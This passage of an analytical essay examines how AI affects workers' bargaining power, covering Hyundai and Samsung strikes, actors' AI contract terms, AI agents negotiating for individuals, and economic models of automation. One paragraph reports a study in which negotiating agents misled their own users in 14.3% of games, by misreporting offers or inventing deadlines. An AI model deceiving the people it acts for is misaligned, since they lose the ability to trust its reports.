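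The strikes probably gained workers more money than they cost them. Between one of Hyundai's earlier offers and the final deal, the bonus rose by half a month's base pay plus 2.7 million won. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) gives average base pay as 40.45 million won a year. At that rate, the increase is worth about 4.4 million won per worker, while 60 unpaid hours cost about 1.2 million. Hyundai might have improved its offer somewhat without the strikes. The World Socialist Web Site, a far-left outlet, regards the deal as a defeat, noting that Hyundai promised to hire 500 production workers after cutting nearly 10,000 jobs over a decade.

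Hyundai and the union are also studying a fixed monthly salary that would replace overtime and night-shift payments, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). Workers would keep their income if robots took over their extra hours. But the automotive professor Kim Pil-soo argues in Lee's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026) that companies would lose flexibility when production fluctuates. Workers would cost more in slack months, which could give Hyundai another reason to employ fewer of them.

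### Samsung's chip workers

AI had made the work of Samsung's chip staff more valuable, and they wanted a share of the profits. AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, a type of chip that only Samsung, its Korean rival SK hynix and the American company Micron make (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*). Samsung had already sold its entire 2026 output of the latest version of this memory.

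In September 2025 SK hynix agreed to pay employees 10% of its operating profit as bonuses for the next ten years. Based on profit forecasts for 2026, the average bonus for that year would be $460,000–477,000 per worker. Samsung's staff noticed the deal, and membership of their union rose from about 6,300 that September to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union's chairman told reporters that about 200 employees had left for SK hynix in four months, so some of Samsung's workers had a better outside option as well as a stronger union.

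Samsung's unions demanded 15% of operating profit, a 7% pay rise and an end to the cap that held bonuses to half of base salary. Management offered about 13%, but only for 2026. According to The Next Web's *Samsung wants its union back at the table*, the main dispute was over whether Samsung would put a lasting formula in writing. With a one-off payment, workers would have had to negotiate again the following year, when chips might be less scarce.

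A one-day walkout in April reportedly cut output during the affected shift by 58% in contract chipmaking and 18% in memory chips. The unions then called an 18-day strike from 21 May. JPMorgan expected the strike to reduce revenue by just over 4 trillion won, while industry estimates of potential losses ranged from 30 to 100 trillion won. The government mediated, and the two sides settled shortly before the strike was due to begin.

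Samsung will set aside 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit for special bonuses in shares, plus 1.5% in cash. The arrangement lasts ten years, provided the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035, according to the Miami Herald. Workers can sell a third of their shares immediately and the rest in stages over two years. The deal also includes an average pay rise of 6.2%, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026).

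News reports give very different figures for the Samsung bonus because they describe different workers and use different profit forecasts. The average in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reportedly set to distribute up to $26.6 billion to staff* covers the whole chip division. The higher figure from Jin and Yang of Reuters is for a memory worker earning a salary of 80 million won, and includes an ordinary cash bonus of 40 million won. eNCA's *Samsung workers approve bonus deal after big AI profits* uses a market estimate of annual profit. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support, easing strike fears* breaks down the special bonus by business unit.

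| Bonus for 2026 | Who would get it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 513 million won ($339,000) | The average chip employee | Tom's Hardware |
| About $370,000 | Each of about 78,000 eligible employees | eNCA |
| 626 million won ($416,000) | A memory worker on 80 million won, ordinary bonus included | Jin and Yang |
| 630 million won | Memory staff, special bonus only | Digital Today |
| 180 million won | Contract chipmaking and chip design staff, special bonus only | Digital Today |
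| 6 million won | Consumer electronics staff, special bonus only | Digital Today |

The gap within the chip division comes from how Samsung splits the bonus pool. Digital Today's figures assume an annual operating profit of 340 trillion won, which would put 35.7 trillion in the pool. Samsung will divide 40% of this among all 78,000 chip employees, or about 183 million won each. The rest will go to the memory unit. Samsung pays out a larger share of profit than SK hynix, but divides it among more than twice as many people.

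Members approved the deal with 73.7% of the vote. Support was 80.6% in the largest union, where most members work in chips, but only 21.1% in a second union, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. A third union, made up mainly of consumer electronics staff, went to court to try to block the deal.

### Actors and synthetic performers

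SAG-AFTRA, the American film and television actors' union, won limits on AI in 2026 without a strike. Its 2023 strike had disrupted the industry, so the studios knew how much harm another might do. Members approved the contract with 91.42% of votes on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, as Dalton (2026) notes in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*.

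The contract covers two kinds of AI performance. A digital replica imitates a real actor, who must consent and be paid. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that does not directly copy any real actor, so a producer has no one to pay for the performance. Studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer must show that the character adds "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica.

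The contract doesn't define that phrase. The producer makes its case, and the union has the right to negotiate over the planned use. If they can't agree, the union can take the dispute to an outside arbitrator for a ruling. The arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts as "value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the comparison with replicas makes the requirement very restrictive, because synthetic performers can do little that replicas can't.

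The union can ask the arbitrator for more than the pay an actor would have received. Suppose an actor costs 100 and a synthetic performer costs 10. If the producer expects to lose half of its disputes and pay damages of 100 each time, the synthetic performer costs 60 on average, which is still cheaper than the actor. With damages of 300, it costs 160. The prospect of damages therefore makes the threat of automation more expensive to carry out. How much more expensive depends on how often arbitrators side with the union and how much they award.

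### Why Samsung's workers won more

Samsung's chip workers gained far more money than Hyundai's workers, even though Hyundai's strikes were longer. AI had made memory chips scarce, and Samsung's first-quarter operating profit had risen nearly eightfold. Hyundai's had fallen by 30.8%, mainly because of American tariffs, so the company had less to share. Within Samsung, the April walkout reportedly disrupted contract chipmaking much more than memory production, yet memory workers will get over three times as much as contract chipmaking workers because memory chips bring in most of the profit.

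Hyundai's workers can stop production because robots can't yet build the cars without them. *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, a column in The Asia Business Daily, predicts that they will have lost this power by 2036 and that strikes will only encourage management to automate faster. The date is a guess, but strikes do give Hyundai a reason to automate. If they stop production for 120 hours a year, robots that keep working would earn the profit Hyundai would otherwise lose in those hours.

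The Georgia plant could weaken the union even before robots reach Korea. If Hyundai can build more cars there, it will lose fewer sales when workers strike at home. The union therefore has good reason to use its strength now to win promises that will still hold if it weakens. But the August deal gives workers mostly pay and leaves employment to later talks. The union can try again in 2027, before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia. Samsung's workers secured a formula for ten years, but they could lose the money if the chip shortage ends and profits fall below the targets.

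The law can also determine what a union can win and what workers risk by striking. Hyundai's union gained the legal right to strike only after a state mediation committee suspended its work on the dispute, and the higher retirement age depends on parliament. As part of the August deal, Hyundai agreed to drop ten provisional orders to seize assets over past union activity (Financial News, *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days*, 2026). Such orders can make workers hesitate to strike even when they could easily stop production.

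### Workers without a union contract

Most American workers can't rely on a union contract. Unions represented about 16.5 million people in 2025, or 11.2% of workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Coverage is 36% in education, training and library jobs but only 4.4% in computer jobs and 1.1% in finance. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell in the jobs most exposed to AI in industries including finance and information, so unions are weakest in some of the industries where workers most need them.

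Some American unions with contracts have won stronger terms than Hyundai's workers. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. When Politico introduced inaccurate AI tools without the union's permission, its reporters forced management into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The contract at ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools.

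The company that decides how subcontracted workers do their jobs may not be their legal employer. South Korea changed its law in March 2026 so that these workers can bargain with any company that substantially controls their working conditions. Hyundai Steel and unions at four of its subsidiaries reached the first agreement under the new law in September (Ahn, 2026, *Hyundai Steel reaches first deal under revised labor law*). The agreement concerns workplace safety, not AI, but the same right could matter a great deal when companies adopt AI, because a company can automate subcontracted work without dismissing any of its own employees.

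Freelancers usually have no single employer to strike against, and if one refuses a job, the client can hire another or use AI. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou on online freelancers after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. Freelancers in occupations exposed to these tools lost work and income, and a strong record did not protect them. A client who hires for one task at a time can switch to AI as soon as the task ends, without layoffs or negotiations.

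### Staff of AI companies

People who develop AI have some leverage without a union. Their skills are rare, and when a leading researcher leaves, often for a rival, the company may lose knowledge that is hard to replace. They can also protest or resign publicly over how their employer tests and uses its models, which may get the attention of customers and regulators.

A strike would hurt an AI company more slowly than it would a chip factory. A finished model can keep serving customers after its developers walk out, at least until something breaks, so the company would mainly lose future improvements. That loss could be large in a close race with competitors. But METR's finding that models are rapidly getting better at AI research suggests that companies may come to depend less on their researchers. If so, staff who want a say over safety or military uses have more power to demand it now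 than they will later.

Staff at a single company also have limited power over the industry, because if they slow their employer down, customers can switch to a competitor. Changing the whole industry's behaviour would take coordinated action at several companies, which is difficult when so few people in computer jobs have a union. Pay in shares can make it harder still, since workers lose money if a dispute lowers the share price. Samsung's chip staff will have this reason to avoid disruption while they wait to sell their shares.

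### Bargaining for a whole industry

Sectoral bargaining, as in Germany, sets terms for many employers in an industry at once. The Hollywood contract comes close, since major studios and streaming services negotiate together. An industry-wide contract on AI could require every employer to give notice, retrain staff or share savings. A firm could no longer undercut its domestic competitors by replacing people on harsher terms, and workers at firms without a strong union would get some protection.

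A more modest proposal is to make ordinary collective bargaining easier. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, recommends passing bills such as the PRO Act, which would strengthen American workers' rights to organise and bargain. The institute produced the brief with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, which would benefit from such laws. Easier organising would help workers at individual firms but would not by itself bind those firms' competitors to the same terms.

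Employers' main objection is that requiring union consent slows the adoption of useful technology. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026) reports that Tesla, which has no company-wide union, had already put its Optimus robots to work on a trial basis in Texas while Hyundai's union was threatening to keep Atlas out. The article also claims that strong unions in Europe have not seriously obstructed humanoid robots, but its examples are weak evidence because the BMW plant is in South Carolina and the Mercedes-Benz plant is in Hungary. After the strikes, Hyundai still planned to introduce robots in Georgia in 2028, so the union has not visibly delayed the first ones.

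Delaying automation can sometimes benefit the economy. In the earlier example of rent dissipation, the machine cost 60 and the replaced worker could produce 40 elsewhere, so a union that blocked the machine would save the economy 20. If the machine cost only 30, blocking it would waste 10. As AI gets cheaper, society loses more when unions block it outright, and the case for bargaining over compensation, retraining or a share of profits gets stronger. Foreign competition limits what such bargaining can achieve, because a national agreement that stops Korean carmakers from undercutting one another does not bind a factory in Texas.

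## AI as adviser and negotiator for individuals

People without a union can still get better terms from a bank, an insurer or an employer if they know their rights and argue well. Organisations already pay for that skill. A bank handles thousands of similar complaints and can spread the cost of its lawyers over all of them, whereas a customer may dispute one charge in ten years. If the charge is $300 and a lawyer costs $500, the bank knows the customer will give up. If AI advice costs $5, the dispute is worth starting even with a 2% chance of winning.

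In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on early in markets where one side has much more experience than the other. These agents carry out tasks such as searching and negotiating on someone's behalf. For example, a family that buys a home once a decade might buy it from someone who sells homes every week. An AI agent could give the family something close to the seller's experience. In the wage formula, good advice can raise *b*, the share of the surplus that a person gets, or *a*, if it helps them find a better alternative.

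### Complaints and job applications

The best field evidence comes from complaints about financial companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. The company named in a complaint decides whether to offer relief, which can be money or something else. A program that detects AI writing flagged almost none of the complaints sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but 9.8% of those sent in March 2024.

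After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief for 49.3% of complaints flagged as AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human-written. People who use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their chances, so Shin and colleagues use instrumental variables. These are conditions that make people more likely to use AI but shouldn't otherwise affect the company's decision. They chose how many households in the complainant's neighbourhood have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. They estimate that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. Before ChatGPT, neither measure was significantly linked to relief, which supports the method, though these neighbourhoods could also have changed in other ways after 2022.

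People who used AI seem to have had weaker prospects to begin with. Shin and colleagues find that AI use is associated with about 22% higher odds of relief when they control only for the date and type of complaint, and about 40% higher odds when they use instrumental variables and further controls. This increase is what we would expect if AI users would otherwise have done worse than average. Early use was also highest in areas where many people speak another language at home, though by 2024 use had evened out across areas.

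Shin and colleagues then ran three experiments in which 1,010 people acted as complaint handlers. The complaints contained the same facts but differed in how clearly and professionally they were written. AI editing made the participants more likely to grant relief, so at least some of the benefit comes from presentation.

The 9.8% figure probably undercounts AI use, because Shin and colleagues flagged a complaint only if the detector put the probability of AI use at 99% or higher. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI wrote or substantially changed 15.3% of complaints by August 2023, and that this share then levelled off at 17.7% through August 2024.

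Job seekers also gain from help with writing. Emma Wiles and co-authors ran a field experiment with nearly half a million newcomers to an online labour market, and gave some of them algorithmic help with their résumés. Those who got help were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied with them, so the quality of the writing was apparently a poor guide to the quality of the worker.

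Insurance appeals and small claims in court require similar skills, but a judge also checks the law. Chatbots have invented precedents, and judges have fined people who cited them. The results on complaints probably apply best to disputes where the law is simple and the letter only has to explain the facts.

### When everyone writes well

These gains are less likely to last if the people who use AI are competing with one another. Suppose 50 people apply for a job and AI makes it ten times quicker to apply. If everyone sends ten times as many applications, each job attracts 500. An applicant's chance at any one job falls from 2% to 0.2%, so sending ten applications gives about the same chance of getting a job as sending one did before, and employers have ten times as many to read. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. They expect platforms to respond by charging for some actions or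 limiting them. A $5 application fee would discourage mass applications, but it would be hardest on people who are out of work.

AI help with complaints can benefit many customers at once, even if all their letters are equally good, because a company can owe money to every customer it has wronged. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $500 each. If 50 people appeal and win, the insurer keeps $475,000. If cheap AI help leads 600 people to appeal and win, it keeps $200,000, and wrongful refusals become much less profitable.

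The benefit that comes only from good presentation is more likely to fade. A complaint handler may take a clear, professional letter as a sign that the customer is serious and might go to court. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, the handler can infer little from it.

Style may matter even less if an AI system reads the complaint. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite financial complaints in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, places, education and social class, and asked three AI systems to choose a remedy. In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, differences in style between groups changed the share that received money by no more than half a percentage point. Changing relevant facts, such as by adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect. But the systems were somewhat arbitrary, making different decisions about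 money for two versions of the same complaint 2.6–6.3% of the time. Priest wrote the instructions for these systems, so a bank's own system could behave differently.

If organisations do come to rely on such systems, an AI adviser will be most useful for identifying which facts matter and which documents prove them. People will also find it easier to make up facts that would win. Organisations would then have good reason to demand more proof, and honest customers who have lost a receipt would be worse off than they are now.

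### Personalised pay and prices

Organisations can use AI to find out how little each worker would accept and how much each customer would pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal describes one version of this, in which companies use detailed data to calculate pay that varies from person to person and is hard to predict. The paper draws on several years of research among ride-hailing drivers and other on-demand workers. Because the pay formulas are secret, interviews with drivers can't establish whether a company bases a driver's pay on the least that driver would accept.

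A company can make more profit if it knows what each worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose three drivers would each bring in 70 and could earn 40, 50 and 60 elsewhere. If the company must pay everyone the same, it does best by paying 50, which gets it two drivers and a profit of 40. If it knows what each driver could earn elsewhere, it can pay them 40, 50 and 60, hire all three and make 60. The first driver loses 10 and the second earns the same as before. Hiring the third driver is good for the economy, but none of the three earns more than they could elsewhere.

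A company that monitors when workers log in, which jobs they turn down and how quickly they accept others can estimate how badly they need the money.

Shahidi and colleagues point out that if customers reveal their preferences through AI agents, firms can match products to them more closely but can also charge more to people who are less sensitive to price. A customer's agent might respond by withholding information. Agents could also protect people from offers that exploit common mistakes, such as phone contracts that don't suit how much the customer uses the phone. Firms may then make their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to because it made searching so easy.

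### Who controls the agent

A driver's AI agent could compare pay with other drivers' agents and refuse low offers, but only if the platform lets it log in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms block or slow down their users' agents, often in secret. Amazon, WhatsApp, the New York Times and other companies restrict automated access in their terms. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

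Platforms have some good reasons for this, since automated traffic costs them money and it's hard to tell a customer's agent from a thief's. But they also profit from customers who don't compare prices. Pattison and colleagues propose that people should normally be able to delegate anything they are entitled to do online, that agents should identify themselves, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and no more than necessary.

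A platform can also offer its own agent. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers can use it only on that platform, like shoes rented at a bowling alley. It may work better than an agent that customers bring with them, since the platform can give it more data and tools, but it may also steer them towards whatever earns the platform most. A free negotiator is likely to be convenient, but people should probably be wary of its advice when it comes from the company they are negotiating with.

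Even if agents are loyal to their users, some people will have better agents, or more of them, than others. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three sources of inequality: whether someone can use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect basic agents to be widely available and the best ones to remain expensive, though open-weight models could limit what companies can charge. Large organisations' advantage is clearest in the number of agents they can run. A landlord with 5,000 flats can use a separate agent to negotiate with each tenant and learn from every negotiation, while each tenant learns only from their own.

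### When agents bargain with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a better agent is worth in a market for real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled without human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In the copy whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

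In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer.

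The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. If people can't tell that their agent is worse, they have no reason to complain or switch, so competition between suppliers won't help them much.

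The traders in *Project Deal* were colleagues with little at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its better model is worth paying for. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large gaps between models, including older ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agents in that study negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property at realistic prices. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

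The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5, the weakest model overall, as the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. This may be partly because the seller had better information. Consumers mostly buy from companies, so if this pattern holds, a shop gains more from a better agent than its customers do.

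Some of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments also served their own users badly. Buyers' agents sometimes went over budget, and sellers' agents sometimes sold at a loss. Buyers' agents with generous budgets settled too readily, although they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. A person who tells an agent the most they can afford may therefore pay more, even if the other side never learns the figure.

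Newer models make fewer gross errors. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between a buyer who knew the demand for a product and a seller who didn't. The weakest of three tiers of model accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. People with cheap agents may soon be able to avoid terrible deals, even if they don't get the best ones.

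However, a more capable model did not always win a larger share. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. Someone choosing an agent would need to know how well it bargains in the role it will play, which general rankings don't measure.

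In Liang and Xu's experiment, how patient each agent was told to be had the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation they could explain. Bargaining theory also predicts that the side in less of a hurry gets more. A seller who needs cash by Friday could therefore tell their agent to act as if there were plenty of time. But in the experiment, both agents knew how patient the other was supposed to be. In a real sale, the buyer's agent has no reason to believe a seller who claims to be in no hurry, and if the bluff fails, the seller still won't have the cash by Friday.

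### Skill at using an agent

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same model and asked them to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won, and could test the instructions as often as they liked.

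The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents did not have this information. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality. In some cases the groups that did better through agents were the ones that did worse in person, so agents could change who loses from bargaining without reducing the losses.

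Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, whereas in *Project Deal* the model mattered and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The two experiments tested different things. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic wrote the instructions for its employees after a short interview with each. Participants in Imas and colleagues' car experiment wrote a whole strategy themselves, which left much more room to do it well or badly. Aggression may also be a poor strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) links warmth to more deals and better results in a large competition between AI negotiators.

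Users also get better results from an agent when they stay involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another AI model. Over 11,200 runs, having a user to consult raised payouts by an average of 13.7%. Payouts did not rise when the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and they rose about half as much when the user took part only at the start.

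The agents also misled their users in 14.3% of games, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. Misleading users didn't lead to better deals, so the final price wouldn't reveal it. A large company can afford to check its agents' records for this. Most individuals would have to read the transcripts themselves, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

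### Bargaining in large groups

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could do much more by letting thousands of people bargain together than by helping each person bargain alone. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase's claim that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Suppose a factory would gain $3 million from polluting more, and the pollution would do $200 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $2 million in total. If the residents have the right to refuse, both sides gain from a deal in which the factory pays each of them, say, $250. But the deal creates a surplus of only $1 million. If finding, informing and negotiating with each resident costs $150, the total is $1.5 million and nobody attempts the deal. At $1 per resident,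 bargaining would cost only $10,000 and leave most of the surplus for the two sides to share.

Agents could form such a group almost instantly. Krier compares the group to a digital union that counterbalances concentrated wealth. Agents could also settle smaller conflicts that nobody now bothers to negotiate, such as how much to charge a delivery van for using a quiet street.

A single resident can hold out for a fortune. To prevent this, Krier suggests that residents privately enter the least they would accept, and that software combine these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other side. Everyone gets the same price, so exaggerating is supposed to bring no benefit and only risk losing the deal. But if everyone must agree, the resident with the highest figure sets the price and could still gain by exaggerating. Krier also suggests taxing whatever value people claim. At 1%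 a year, someone who claims that a view is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

Even if AI makes bargaining easier, some worthwhile deals can still fall through. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no system of voluntary bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. People lose some deals because they bluff, and an AI agent that pursues its user's interests will bluff too.

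Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than Krier about the overall effect. They agree that agents could make it practical to use better ways of matching people, for example with jobs, because an agent can rank thousands of options, which no person has time to do. But they think it's an open question whether people will be better off, since agents also bring congestion, obscure pricing and conflicts of interest. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easier to explain to an agent than a buyer's preferences about the commute, the schools and the light in the kitchen. When preferences are complicated, small misunderstandings can lead to bad deals.

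### Starting rights and wealth

Even if bargaining were free and honest, someone would have to decide who starts with which rights. The table uses the same factory, which gains $3 million by polluting, and assumes the residents can afford to pay.

| Harm to each of 10,000 residents | Residents have the right to refuse | Factory has the right to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Factory pollutes and pays residents $200–300 each | Factory pollutes and pays nothing |
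| $400 | Factory doesn't pollute; nobody pays | Factory doesn't pollute; residents pay it $300–400 each |

The amount of pollution is the same in both columns, as Coase's argument implies, but the residents are at least $200 better off in each case if they start with the right to refuse. A digital union of 10,000 people can sell its permission for a good price only if the factory needs that permission.

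Wealth can change the amount of pollution too. If pollution does $400 of harm to each resident but each can afford to pay only $200, they can't raise the $3 million needed to stop a factory that has the right to pollute. Krier concedes this with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply out of an urgent need for money. He would leave existing law and democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights, and he proposes that governments give people vouchers for AI agents, much as they provide public defenders. For some community decisions, he would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

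Vouchers would reduce differences in negotiating skill more than differences in what people have to bargain with. In wage negotiations, skill is worth little when the surplus is small. If a worker could earn 40 elsewhere and an AI system that does the same job costs 42, the surplus is 2, and an even split gives a wage of 41. An agent that won 90% of the surplus would raise the wage to 41.80. A rule that the employer may not replace the worker would be worth far more to the worker.

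Krier also acknowledges a commitment problem. People with political power can't reliably promise to keep their agreements, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier responds that agents would make such abuses more visible and help audit governments. But exposure deters only governments that have something to fear from the people who find out.

### A harm between firms

Some of the damage from automation may fall on people who aren't part of any negotiation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the cost savings. The workers then spend less, and all the firms in the industry share the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

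In the model, each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. With *N* firms, it chooses:

fraction automated = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Here *s* is the saving per automated task, ℓ is the spending the industry loses per automated task, and *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. The fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k, because together they bear all the lost spending.

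Suppose a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating a task saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, which leaves them with 70 less per task. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry 35 in sales. If there are ten firms and *k* is 100, each firm loses only 3.5 in sales for every task it automates, and it automates 66.5% of its tasks. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

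If every worker has an excellent agent that negotiates severance pay of 20 per automated task, each firm's saving falls to 50. The workers spend half of the severance pay in the industry, so the lost sales fall to 25. The gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly shrinks from 31.5 to 22.5 percentage points. The remaining harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who have no part in talks between a firm and its staff. To close the gap, severance pay would have to replace all 70 of the worker's lost income, which in this example would also cancel the entire saving from automation.

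The firms could agree among themselves to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and its rivals can't easily see how much it has automated. An agreement among only some of the firms would solve only part of the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore argue that the obstacle is incentives, not the cost of negotiating, and that of the policies they examine, only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem.

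A supporter of Krier's view could reply that AI agents might also make agreements easier to enforce. If these agents could cheaply check every firm's payroll and AI use, the firms could sign a binding contract that took effect only once all had signed. No firm could gain by staying out, because the contract would then bind no one. This might work in an industry with a few established firms, but it would be much harder where new or foreign competitors could enter later without signing.

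The size of the harm is also uncertain. In the basic model, the industry produces just as much after automation and sells it at a lower price. The gain to customers who earn their income elsewhere isn't counted in the model's measure of welfare. The model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry, and the gap is smaller if they spend some of it there. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The trap requires workers to lose income that nothing replaces, and so far Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found no widespread loss of jobs in US payroll data. If AI did displace workers on a large scale, better agents could win them more compensation but could not by themselves stop firms from automating too much.

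## What workers can withhold if AI does nearly all the work

However well workers negotiate, their leverage as a group comes mainly from the output that would be lost if they stopped working. People often judge workers' position by the labour share, which measures what workers receive. That can be very different from what they could withhold.

Economists often describe a whole economy with a formula such as:

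Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If firms compete for workers and pay each one what an extra worker adds, labour's share of income equals the exponent on L, which is 0.6, or 60%. If a fifth of workers stop working, output falls by 12.5%, because 0.8^0.6 = 0.875. If all workers stop, output falls to zero, so together they can withhold more than the 60% share they receive.

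In a second economy, machines can do everything. They would produce 100 units of output alone, and people add only 1 more. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by about 1%. The table compares these two economies with two others in which workers receive 5% of income.

| Economy | Labour share | Loss if a fifth stop | Loss if half stop | Loss if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are essential: K^0.4 × L^0.6 | 60% | 12.5% | 34% | 100% |
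| People are essential: K^0.95 × L^0.05 | 5% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 100% |
| People add 5 to the machines' 95 | 5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| People add 1 to the machines' 100 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

With a labour share of 5%, a total stoppage could cost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether machines can manage alone.

The owners of the machines lose less from a strike than the economy does, because they don't pay strikers. Suppose output is 100 and wages are 60. If a fifth of workers strike, output falls by 12.5 but owners save 12 in wages, so they lose only 0.5. If half of workers strike, the owners lose 4, and if everyone does, they lose their whole income of 40. Owners' losses grow much faster than the number of strikers, which is why workers gain so much from acting together. But if workers add only 1 to output and earn 1, the owners lose nothing even if everyone strikes.

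These formulas treat all workers as interchangeable, so they leave out the extra leverage of groups such as dockers and lorry drivers.

### Essential work and the price of computing power

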